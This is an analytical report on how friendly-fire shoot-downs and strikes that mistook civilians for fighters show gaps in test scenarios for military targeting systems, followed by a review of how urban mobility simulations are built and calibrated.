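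Aegis had measured the flight correctly, so a test that only compared its tracks with true positions would have given it a good score. To expose the failure, a scenario would have needed a crew at the consoles, a surface gun battle, and a late airliner leaving an airport that fighters also used. It would also have needed a parked military aircraft whose transponder reply the crew could attach to the wrong track, which few scenario writers would have thought to include before 1988.

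### Two Patriot losses in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members.

The battery's radar detected an object descending toward it that did not respond to IFF (identification friend or foe) signals. According to the British board of inquiry, the Tornado's IFF had probably failed without warning its crew. The software classified the track as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defense.

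The board found that the classification criteria were too broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq might have. It also found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats instead of on recognizing false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A useful test scenario would have included friendly jets flying past the battery on their way back to base, some with failed transponders, and given the crew credit for holding fire.

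On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. To reproduce this error, a test scenario would have needed friendly jets returning from strikes at heights and speeds that could produce false missile tracks, and a crew that expected real missiles.

The Defense Science Board examined Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary in 2005. It found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, and that training exercises had revealed the problem many times before. It also criticized the weak links between Patriot batteries and other sensors. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and operators had learned from them to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in the war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and there were only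 nine engagements with Iraqi missiles, or more than 4,000 sorties for each engagement.

That ratio should have influenced the test scenarios. The finding about exercises is more discouraging because it means an important fault had already appeared in a test and nobody had made sure it was fixed.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752

Early on January 8, 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air-defense unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737, killing all 176 people on board. Iran expected an American response but had kept Tehran's airport open, and the flight had left about an hour late.

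Iranian investigators reported that the crew had not realigned the launcher's radar with north after the unit moved. Its bearings were therefore wrong by more than 100 degrees, and an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be flying toward Tehran. The operator classified it as a threat and tried to report it to his command center. The message did not get through, and he fired without the required approval.

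Iran was investigating its own forces, and a Canadian forensic team criticized Iran's report for offering too little evidence. The team found no sign that the attack was premeditated. The radar misalignment is still a plausible explanation, and a test could easily reproduce it by rotating the radar picture, cutting the link to the command center and continuing civil departures. A crew might catch the error by noticing that every airliner's radar position disagreed with the position it was broadcasting, but they couldn't make that comparison in a test without airliners.

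### USS Gettysburg

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet, which had been refueling other aircraft, ejected just before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it shortly before firing. An early-warning aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble. The cruiser's IFF intermittently showed old replies or failed to match replies with tracks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which summarizes the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that Link 16 had also gone down for about three hours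 earlier that night.

The crew labeled the two jets "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been attacking the strike group, which shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. A new shift had taken over while the jets were returning, and its members didn't know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the strike group's battle watch captain didn't order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

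Investigators mostly blamed the cruiser's commanding officer and also criticized the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training among the causes. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Commanders had also reassigned some strike jets to air defense that night, which surprised the cruiser's captain.

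The jet was behaving normally. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes the mistake as puzzling, because a refueling flight is slow and predictable and the Gettysburg's sensors were far better than those of the Vincennes in 1988. But a jet landing on a carrier, like an incoming missile, descends toward the ships that defend the carrier.

A test scenario would have needed jets returning just after a real raid, a change of shift, a late change to the flight plan and an intermittent IFF fault. It would also have needed several ships because, according to a Navy officer who spoke to reporters, the IFF problem was not limited to cruisers. The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis faults.

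### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on March 2, 2026, local time, in the first days of the war with Iran, according to US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that this happened during Iranian attacks and that all six crew members ejected safely. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, also gives the number of jets as three.

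It is less certain what shot the jets down. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* said early on that most people suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with initial reports, wrote that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had launched three missiles. Rogoway (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, finds this credible because all six crew members survived and one jet's damage suggested a smaller warhead than most ground-based missiles carry. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, noted in June that nobody had corroborated the single-fighter account. That account seems likelier, but it is still unofficial.

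No one has established what the Kuwaiti side detected, either. The Aviationist could not determine which IFF modes the aircraft were using, and thought they were probably not all on Link 16. Iranian drones had just entered Kuwaiti airspace. Iranian pilots, who have an obvious interest in saying so, later claimed on state television that two F-5 fighters had bombed an American base in Kuwait from very low altitude, and that the confusion had led to the shoot-down.

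An unverified video appears to show the Kuwaiti jet firing from close range. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* calls it highly improbable that a pilot would make the same mistake three times at that distance. But in 1994, two American F-15 pilots misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq by eye and shot them down, killing 26 people.

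CENTCOM said in March that the cause was under investigation. In June, The Aviationist's *F-15E Pilot Downed Over Iran Had Also Survived Kuwaiti Friendly Fire Shootdown* (2026) still listed the pilot's failure to identify the jets as the most important open question. A test based on the case would need two allied air forces with incomplete data links, and real attackers arriving a few minutes before friendly jets. But if a fighter pilot did fire, the case is better evidence about human identification under pressure than about software that classifies tracks.

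The American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026, is not part of this group because another US aircraft had targeted it, as Slayton reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026).

### Mechanisms without rates

An investigation can establish that a particular chain of events is possible. The Tornado investigation, for example, showed that an aircraft's IFF can fail without the crew noticing. Testers can take such a failure directly from a report and build it into a scenario.

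But the reports can't show how often a mechanism leads to a shoot-down. On the Gettysburg, the IFF and Link 16 had been failing for weeks, yet the cruiser fired on friendly jets on only one night. To estimate a rate, an analyst would need to know how many friendly jets flew past the ship during those weeks and how many of them the crew briefly mislabeled. Navies formally investigate when a ship fires a missile, but rarely when an operator labels a jet hostile and corrects the label twenty seconds later.

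Counts of losses don't help much in estimating the risk of friendly fire per flight. In the Congressional Research Service's list, friendly fire destroyed three of the four F-15Es that the United States lost outright, but that share doesn't account for the number of flights. The three also went down in one incident, so they are closer to one event than to three.

### How the mix of aircraft changes an alarm

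As with launchers and decoys, a known error rate can mislead if the test has the wrong mix. Suppose a classifier labels 99 percent of hostile tracks hostile, and wrongly does the same to 0.5 percent of all other tracks. These figures are invented, as are the two scenarios:

| | Test scenario | Quiet day in a war |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 20 | 1 |
| Neutral tracks | 5 | 499 |
| Correct alarms, on average | 19.8 | 0.99 |
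| False alarms, on average | 0.025 | 2.495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 99.9% | 28% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both scenarios. In the test, a crew that fires at every alarm is almost always right. On the quiet day, the crew gets about 3.5 alarms, and roughly 2.5 of them are friendly jets or airliners. The test would probably not reveal this problem, because the chance that it produces no false alarms is 0.995⁵, or about 97.5 percent.

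The Defense Science Board's summary gives a ratio of 4,000 friendly flights to each hostile missile. At that ratio, this classifier would produce about 20 false alarms for each correct one. Its developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.5 percent to about 0.025 percent to make half its alarms correct. This comparison overstates the danger for any one battery, since most of the 41,000 sorties probably never came near it.

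A higher alarm threshold could let through a missile that might kill a hundred sailors, so it is usually better to keep the sensitive alarm and check again before firing. If the second check confirms every real missile but only one false alarm in ten, the quiet day would leave an average of 0.99 correct alarms and about 0.25 false ones, so about 80 percent would be correct.

This works only if the second check can succeed where the first one failed. A crew that checks an IFF label on another screen fed by the same faulty IFF learns nothing new. The calculation also treats each track separately, but a fault in the ship's IFF affects every returning jet, so a classifier with a low average error rate may still raise false alarms on a whole flight at once.

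### Putting ordinary traffic into tests

Recordings of real flights are the cheapest source of tracks for harmless aircraft. Most airliners broadcast their identity, position and altitude at least once a second, and receivers on the ground store the data. A test team can take one day's flights over the Persian Gulf, convert them into radar tracks and transponder replies, and feed them to the system's software along with simulated missiles. The simulated traffic then follows real flight paths, including the way departures bunch together around an airport.

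However, such a recording contains only aircraft that were broadcasting, so it omits airliners with dead transponders and most military aircraft. The recorded aircraft also can't respond, so none will turn away if the crew radios a warning. A recording made in peacetime won't resemble wartime traffic, when airlines cancel some flights and route the rest through the few corridors still open.

Simulated airliners can answer the radio, change course or lose their transponders only if a programmer includes those behaviors. The programmer is likely to start with published routes and timetables, which produce punctual flights down the middle of each corridor. Traffic generated this way would not include late departures like those of Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International Airlines 752, both of which were shot down.

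Live aircraft give the radar real reflections, with the fading and clutter that simulations tend to get wrong. But range staff clear the airspace before anyone fires a real missile, so the most realistic shots happen in an almost empty sky. In tracking exercises without live missiles, chartered jets can play airliners, but safety officers want them to keep to assigned altitudes with their transponders on, which rules out the hardest cases. An uncrewed target such as the QF-16 could play a friendly jet with no radio or IFF, since it has no crew to endanger.

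All three sources lack irregular flights unless testers add them, which takes little more than editing when the source is a recording. In a recorded day of 5,000 flights, a team might delete the transponder replies of 25, send 50 to a different airport and delay 100 after the air-defense crew has received the timetable. It should also add a damaged friendly jet that flies home slowly, low and outside its corridor, without answering calls.

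Testers will want these cases to be much more common in tests than in war, so they must reweight the results by how often each fault really occurs. Investigations don't give that rate, but maintenance records may show how often transponders and IFF equipment fail per thousand flying hours. The test can measure how often a crew then mistakes the silent aircraft for an enemy.

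## Strike investigations: how real civilians were misread

Civilians on the ground carry no transponder, so people watching from the air have to judge them by where they go and what they do. Militaries, journalists and human rights groups have reconstructed several strikes in which observers mistook civilians for fighters. Testers can compare their simulated civilians with these accounts of what the real civilians were doing at the time.

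### Uruzgan, 2010

Before dawn on February 21, 2010, an American special forces team and Afghan soldiers entered a village in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, to look for insurgents. Some miles away, a gunship crew noticed vehicles flashing their headlights at each other. A Predator drone crew in Nevada then followed three vehicles for more than three hours while image analysts in Florida watched the same video.

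The passengers included shopkeepers, students, people going to see doctors, and families. They drove together because the road ran through Taliban territory. The Los Angeles Times later obtained a transcript of the crew's conversations, which shows how the observers interpreted the trip:

| What the passengers did | What the observers made of it |
|---|---|
| Flashed headlights as they met in the dark | Signals between fighters |
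| Drove in a group | An enemy force gathering |
| Stopped at dawn to pray | Something the Taliban do |
| Turned away from the village | An attempt to outflank the troops |
| Brought children | Adolescents, who might be fighters |

When the analysts in Florida reported a child, a member of the drone crew doubted that children would be out at that hour. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the Army, found that the attack had killed up to 23 civilians and wounded 12. A later American count was 15 or 16 dead. McHale blamed the drone crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting" and command posts that had failed to pass on evidence that the vehicles posed no threat.

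Most of what the crew saw could not help them distinguish fighters from travelers. If nine in ten Taliban convoys and nine in ten civilian convoys stop for dawn prayers, seeing men pray doesn't help an observer identify the convoy. But over three hours, many such signs can make an observer feel certain.

### Kabul, 2021

On August 29, 2021, an American drone followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for about eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Commanders had intelligence that the Islamic State's Afghan branch would use a white Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer for an American aid group, Nutrition and Education International.

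Ahmadi picked up colleagues, stopped at buildings around the city and dropped people off. At his office he filled plastic containers with water, because his neighborhood had run short, and loaded them into the trunk. The strike team mistook the stops for contacts with militants and the containers for explosives. A missile hit the car when he parked at home, killing him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

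The Pentagon at first defended the strike, partly because a second explosion seemed to confirm that there was a bomb. New York Times reporters then found security-camera video of Ahmadi and his colleagues filling the containers. On September 17 the head of CENTCOM called the strike a mistake, and the military later judged that a propane tank had probably caused the second blast. Air Force Lieutenant General Sami Said, who reviewed the case, found no violation of the law. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. He also found that a child was visible on the military's surveillance video two minutes before launch, though he thought the child was easy to miss in real time.

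Watching someone for longer does not always make a mistake less likely. If, hypothetically, one in ten ordinary stops looks suspicious from above, a driver who makes ten independent stops has a 65 percent chance of making at least one that looks suspicious and a 26 percent chance of making at least two. A simulated driver who appears on the operator's screen for only one stop cannot make two. Tests made of short encounters therefore leave out the gradual buildup of coincidences that misled the team in Kabul.

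### Minab, 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

The US military has officially acknowledged very little. In March it announced an investigation and assigned it to a general from outside CENTCOM. On May 19 CENTCOM's commander said the inquiry was "coming to an end," according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The Associated Press' *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren 4 months ago* (2026) reported on July 1 that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings. In mid-October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*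 (2026), a partisan site's summary of a Bloomberg story, reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the November 3 elections at the earliest.

Nearly everything else known about the inquiry comes from officials who spoke to reporters. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible. CENTCOM had taken the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. The school building had once belonged to the base, and the targeting records still listed it as military.

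The school's separation from the base had been visible in satellite images for years. According to the Times, the fence between them was built between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a December 2025 image showing newly painted grounds and walls and people standing in front of the building. The school also had a website.

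An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. CNN's Zachary Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about severely outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency" at the start of the war. If these accounts are right, both the analyst's record and the database warnings could have saved the school.

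#### What remains in dispute

Crust News gives the Minab prosecutor's final death toll as 156, including 120 pupils, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission called the attack indiscriminate and rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had strayed, according to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), written for an antiwar outlet. That fits the press accounts, in which the missiles hit the building that planners had aimed at but misidentified. The State Department said it did not find the mission's report credible.

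AI's role is the hardest part to establish. CENTCOM used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted former military officials as saying in March that people had built the list containing the Minab base over many years and had failed to notice the changes. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concluded that a chatbot had probably not been decisive in choosing the target.

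By September, officials familiar with the inquiry were describing heavy reliance on AI as one factor in the strike, alongside old intelligence and hurried planning, according to Bloomberg's account as reported in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag inconsistent intelligence about the site, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's retelling of the same story. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data," and later added a feature that looks for such inconsistencies.

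These accounts can all be true. Nothing published shows that software selected the school or misclassified children as soldiers. The charge is that people relied on software to catch an error it probably wasn't checking for.

Testers could check for this before a war by planting obsolete entries in a target list. If 10 of 1,000 entries were out of date, staff and software that together caught nine of them would leave one wrong site on the list, and catching only half would leave five. The test would have to run at wartime speed, because the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half.

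### Counting the causes

Larry Lewis has probably done more than anyone to look for patterns across such cases. He studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the US military and later worked at CNA, a nonprofit research organization that advises the armed services. He read the military's records of many incidents and classified how each one went wrong. He separates misidentification, in which observers take civilians for fighters, from collateral harm, in which an attack on a real target also hits people nearby. Estimating the blast area helps prevent collateral harm, but it does little to protect an engineer carrying cans of water whom observers have mistaken for a fighter.

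In a 2013 study, much of it classified, Lewis found that drone strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. The two kinds of aircraft may have flown different missions, so the ratio doesn't show that the drones themselves caused the difference. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski proposed that software could warn of people entering a target area, or of differences between the pictures used to plan a strike and the latest ones. Working software of the second kind might have caught the error at Minab.

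Counts of misidentification depend heavily on who investigates. In 2021, New York Times reporter Azmat Khan analyzed more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of alleged civilian casualties, mostly from the air war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The military's documents recorded misidentification in only 4 percent of cases. At the sites the Times visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. By the Times's figures, misidentifications killed or injured more than twice as many people per incident as other incidents did.

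Military investigators had little chance of finding what Khan found because they rarely visited the strike sites. In a 2020 review of 228 American investigations, Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute and the Center for Civilians in Conflict found that only 16 percent included a site visit. Investigators who rely on the strike team's video will tend to interpret it as the team did.

### Would a scripted civilian do that?

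Water cans like Ahmadi's are easy to add to a simulation, but a programmer needs a reason to add them, because simulated villagers who only walk and drive don't need to carry anything. If the only people carrying containers are bombers, the software can learn to treat any container as a sign of the enemy, just as it can learn to look for hot engines. Testers should therefore give villagers and fighters the same cans.

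In simulations, scripted civilian cars usually follow separate routes, so vehicles that stay together are likely to be a military column. The Uruzgan travelers drove together because they were afraid of the Taliban. To reproduce this behavior, a simulation would need to model villagers' knowledge of which roads are dangerous, or at least include a rule that some families travel together.

A scenario writer could easily share the drone crew's doubt that children would be out before dawn. If a script sends all the civilians home at dusk, only enemies are left outside at night. Real civilians set out early for distant hospitals, water their fields at night when it's cooler, and flee in the dark. Live trials have the same gap if the role players go off duty in the evening.

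People also run toward explosions. In Baghdad in July 2007, an American helicopter crew fired on a group of men that included two Reuters employees. A van then stopped to pick up one of the wounded, and the crew, who thought its occupants might be collecting bodies and weapons, fired again, killing the driver and wounding his two children. To reproduce this case, a test would have to include simulated civilians who come back after a strike, some with vehicles, and pick up people or objects, not only civilians who ignore the strike or scatter.

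A simulation is least likely to include a building whose use has changed. Programmers often take the map and the people from the same data, so if the database lists a barracks, the simulated building fills with soldiers and the record is always right. To reproduce the Minab strike, testers have to give the system one description of the site and put something different at the site itself. The problem extends beyond schools, because the clinic next door was also once part of the base, and OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that it was hit too.

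### Human mistakes and a skewed sample

A fair objection is that people made most of these mistakes, so the cases may be weak evidence about software. Fear for comrades on the ground doesn't affect a classifier's output, and its confidence doesn't rise over three hours of watching unless engineers built it to accumulate evidence that way. A classifier might have ignored the prayers and flagged the school's playground.

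That objection limits what the cases prove about machines, but civilians would still behave in the ways listed. Ahmadi would have carried his water whether a person or a machine was watching. Software can also repeat analysts' interpretations if they label its training pictures or maintain the database it draws on. It also makes errors of its own. Air Force Times describes an experimental Air Force targeting program that, in 2021, was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90 percent. A general blamed the training data. Recognition software has improved greatly since then, but data that don't match the battlefield would still be a problem.

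Outsiders often can't tell whether a mistake was made by a person or a machine. After an American strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in Iraq in February 2024, the military told Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, that it could not determine whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Testers who wanted to compare human and machine errors would need the armed forces to record which strikes did.

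The sample is also badly skewed. Uruzgan, Kabul and Minab became famous because many people died and journalists pursued the story. As with the shoot-downs, these cases can't show how often crews misread civilians, because nobody investigates when a crew watches a convoy and correctly lets it go.

Counting every strike in one area reduces selection bias. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal did this for their 2017 article *The Uncounted*, visiting the sites of 103 airstrikes in northern Iraq. They found that one in five had killed civilians, while the coalition claimed the rate was about one in 157. In roughly half of those strikes, they found no sign of an Islamic State target nearby, which they attributed largely to poor or outdated intelligence. Their figure is the share of strikes that killed civilians, but testers want a system's error rate per civilian observed. Trials can measure that by repeatedly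 presenting the system with the behaviors described in the investigations and counting its errors.

### Fewer people to study the cases

The Pentagon created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence after the Kabul strike. Then Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called for the center in an August 2022 plan, along with specialists in the commands that run operations and common records of civilian harm. Congress wrote the center into law that December. By March 2025, news outlets were reporting that the Pentagon planned to close it.

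In February 2026, according to Air Force Times, which cites Politico, Hegseth cut the center's workforce by about 90 percent and CENTCOM's civilian-casualty team from ten people to one. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, fewer than 20 such staff remained in the department, and none of them had reviewed the Minab site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg counted the cuts among the causes. Ten people would have had more time than one to look at a recent photograph, though a full team might still have missed the school if it had worked from the same database.

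The cuts also matter for testing, because a center that collected cases like these would have been the obvious authority on simulated civilians, a role the Pentagon's instruction on models assigns to no one.

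## Simulated patterns of life and the data behind them

Nobody in the Pentagon has to confirm that simulated civilians behave realistically, so a team that needs a town for its drone to fly over would probably use one from research on cities. Geographers and computer scientists simulate whole populations to study traffic, epidemics and disasters, and American intelligence research programs fund much of the work. Their models give each simulated person, called an agent, a home, an occupation and reasons to go out. These agents behave far more plausibly than simulated villagers who walk set routes, but most of what their builders know about human movement comes from places at peace.

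### Building the town

Builders of these simulations start with a synthetic census, a list of invented people whose combined characteristics match official statistics. *HumoNet*, by Kim, Thakur and colleagues, describes how Oak Ridge National Laboratory makes one for Knoxville, Tennessee. The US government publishes anonymous census records of individuals only for areas of at least 100,000 people. The laboratory's software copies those records into neighborhoods of 600 to 3,000 people, aiming to keep each neighborhood's totals for characteristics such as age, sex and occupation within the census's margin of error. If a neighborhood has 40 nurses, the software might place 25 copies of one nurse's record there and 15 of another's.

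Each agent then needs places to live, work and study. Reia, de Arruda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Urban Patterns-of-Life Simulation*, take buildings from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, and distribute each neighborhood's residents among its homes according to building size. Workers get a workplace within 15 kilometers where possible, and children get the nearest school. Any other building that isn't a restaurant or a place of recreation counts as a workplace, so the simulation could assign workers to an abandoned barracks.

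Models differ in what makes an agent leave home. In the Patterns of Life simulation, by Andreas Züfle of Emory University and colleagues, agents meet their needs in the order that the psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed. According to Emory University's *Patterns of Life Simulation*, they look after sleep, food and shelter first, then money, then company. An agent whose roommate moves out may have to find a cheaper apartment or a better job. Agents make friends at recreation sites, and friendships fade if they stop meeting.

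Reia and colleagues use a simpler version, in which an agent's needs for food, company and errands grow steadily and the agent makes a trip when one of them passes 1. If hunger grows by 0.125 an hour, the agent goes to a restaurant every eight hours. Each agent ranks ten restaurants, and the probability of choosing the one ranked r is proportional to 1/r^ξ, where ξ sets how strongly the agent prefers higher-ranked restaurants. If ξ is 1, the first choice gets 34 percent of the visits and the second gets 17 percent.

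HumoNet's agents follow sequences of activities instead. Kim and colleagues use phone-location records to find what kind of place people tend to visit next, such as a shop after a restaurant, and send the agent to the nearest place of that kind. No agent copies a real person's route, which protects privacy. A traffic simulator then moves each car along real roads second by second, with lane changes and jams.

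Some of HumoNet's simplifications would matter in drone tests. Kim and colleagues assume that every agent owns a car and that people on foot meet no obstacles. In their run with 50,000 agents, more people got home after midnight than in a smaller run, apparently because of traffic jams. A drone team that used this simulated town would find civilians out at night, but for a reason that would hardly apply in farming country.

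Language models could supply behavior that rule writers forget. In 2023 a team led by Stanford researchers put 25 agents controlled by a language model in a small simulated town and gave one of them the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Other agents passed on the invitation and came to the party, though nobody had written rules for one. A similar simulation might also produce a funeral without rules for it. *TrajGenAgent* (Li, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate people's movements through a city.

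Simple agents need much less computation, though. *HD-GEN* (Amiri, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster version of Patterns of Life that simulated ten days for 150,000 agents in about 29 hours, including setup, on a laptop processor. If a language model made five decisions a day for each agent, the same run would require 7.5 million requests.

### Making the town match real people

Builders calibrate a simulation by adjusting its settings until its output resembles measurements of real people. They often compare the number of trips per day and the radius of gyration, which measures how widely a person ranges. If a device records a person at n positions r₁, …, rₙ, and r̄ is the average position, the radius is

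r_g = √[(|r₁ − r̄|² + … + |rₙ − r̄|²) / n].

Suppose someone spends 15 hours a day at home and 9 hours at a job 4 kilometers away, and a phone records their position every hour. The average position is 1.5 kilometers from home. The radius of gyration, the root-mean-square distance from that average position, is √[(15 × 1.5² + 9 × 2.5²) / 24], or about 1.94 kilometers. *Modeling Human Spatial Mobility Patterns with the Lévy Flight Cluster Model* (2025) compares simulated people with 293 real devices using this measure and the length of each move.

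Two towns can match exactly on both measures and still look completely different to a drone. Each of these invented towns has 1,000 adults. In one, they commute to jobs 4 kilometers away. In the other, which has run out of food, they walk 4 kilometers to a single aid depot and queue through the night:

| | Working town | Hungry town |
|---|---|---|
| Trips per person per day | 2 | 2 |
| Radius of gyration | 1.94 km | 1.94 km |
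| Time away from home | 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 1 a.m. to 10 a.m. |
| People out at 3 a.m. | 0 | 1,000 |
| Largest gathering | 20, at a workplace | 1,000, at the depot |

If the drone's software learned in the working town that only soldiers gather at night, it could nominate everyone in the queue as a target. Li and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a simulation can match statistics for a whole population even when individual journeys are implausible.

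Calibration can also fail on its own terms. Amiri, Yang and Züfle (2024), in *GeoLife+*, fitted Patterns of Life to records of real people in Beijing. They used an evolutionary search to tune 63 settings, such as walking speed. They scored each run by

similarity = 1 − average of |simulated − real| / real,

where the average covers four measures: the mean, median and longest trip, and an average distance per person per day. Their abstract also lists trip counts and radius of gyration among the features they took from the Beijing records, but neither enters the score.

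The best settings scored 0.93 with 182 agents. With 100,000 agents the score fell to 0.25, and the average trip shrank to about 430 meters, compared with 3.7 kilometers in the real records. The simulation adds places of recreation as the population grows, so agents find one close to home. A tester who calibrated the simulation for a village and then enlarged it to a city would therefore get people whose trips are unrealistically short.

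Reia and colleagues use a more lenient score, S = 1 − d/√2, where d is the Euclidean distance between the simulated and real shares of trips that end at home, work, school, restaurants, recreation and errands. Most of their cities score above 0.80. But if the real shares were 35, 15, 5, 10, 10 and 25 percent, a simulation that unrealistically sent people to all six kinds of place equally often would score 0.82.

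### Whose movements the data record

The Beijing records come from GeoLife, a project in which Microsoft Research Asia collected GPS data from 182 volunteers between 2007 and 2012. According to *The Patterns of Life Human Mobility Simulation* (2024), the project recorded most of them for only a few hours or even minutes. Amiri, Yang and Züfle could use just 45 people for their calibration. They found at most 25 active on any one day in a city of more than 20 million, and wrote that finding representative patterns from so few appears impossible. Researchers still use GeoLife because it is one of the few public datasets of its kind.

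Commercial phone data cover many more people, but with few records for each. HumoNet draws on 12.4 million records from 170,470 phone users in Knoxville over 15 days in January 2023, or about 73 records per person and fewer than five a day. Kim and colleagues kept only people with at least one recorded stop every day, which excludes anyone whose phone was off for a day. They found where each phone was most often at night and assigned its owner the nearest home in the synthetic census, so a night watchman would appear to live near the warehouse he guards.

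Income, education, age and sex all affect who appears in phone data. Joshua Blumenstock and Nathan Eagle found in 2010 that phone owners in Rwanda were considerably wealthier and better educated than the general population, and more often male. In 2021 Amanda Coston and colleagues checked an American phone-location panel against voting records from North Carolina and found that it was less likely to include older and nonwhite voters.

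People missing from phone records distort the results only if they move differently from the people included. Amy Wesolowski and colleagues tested this in 2013 with records of nearly 15 million phone users in Kenya and found that estimates of mobility were surprisingly robust to large differences in phone ownership. This supports using phone records to model how malaria spreads between regions. The drone's testers need finer detail, such as what a boy with goats or a woman fetching water does at five in the morning, and those may be the people without phones.

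Travel surveys reach people without phones but have other gaps. The 2017 US National Household Travel Survey, which several of these models rely on, covered only one day of each respondent's travel. Reia and colleagues found that it included too few students compared with the census. In metropolitan Cleveland, where the two sources agreed best, students were 17 percent of the survey's respondents and 21 percent of the population. The survey had only 382 respondents there, for 2.1 million residents. In their model every child under 16 is a student, so some of the missing students are probably children.

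### Moving a model to another place

Anyone can load a new city's map into Patterns of Life, but the map doesn't include data on how residents behave. Reia and colleagues tested how well one set of habits suits different places by running the same settings for eight American metropolitan areas. The match scores for the number of trips people make in a day ranged from 0.66 in Austin to 0.94 in Columbus, and the researchers concluded that Austin needed its own calibration. Tuning the settings for Cleveland raised its score from 0.89 to 0.96. In San Jose, where simulated commutes were long, the researchers had to let agents travel faster before errands and recreation reached the expected level. The test covered only American metropolitan areas, so it doesn't show how well the settings would suit a farming district in another country.

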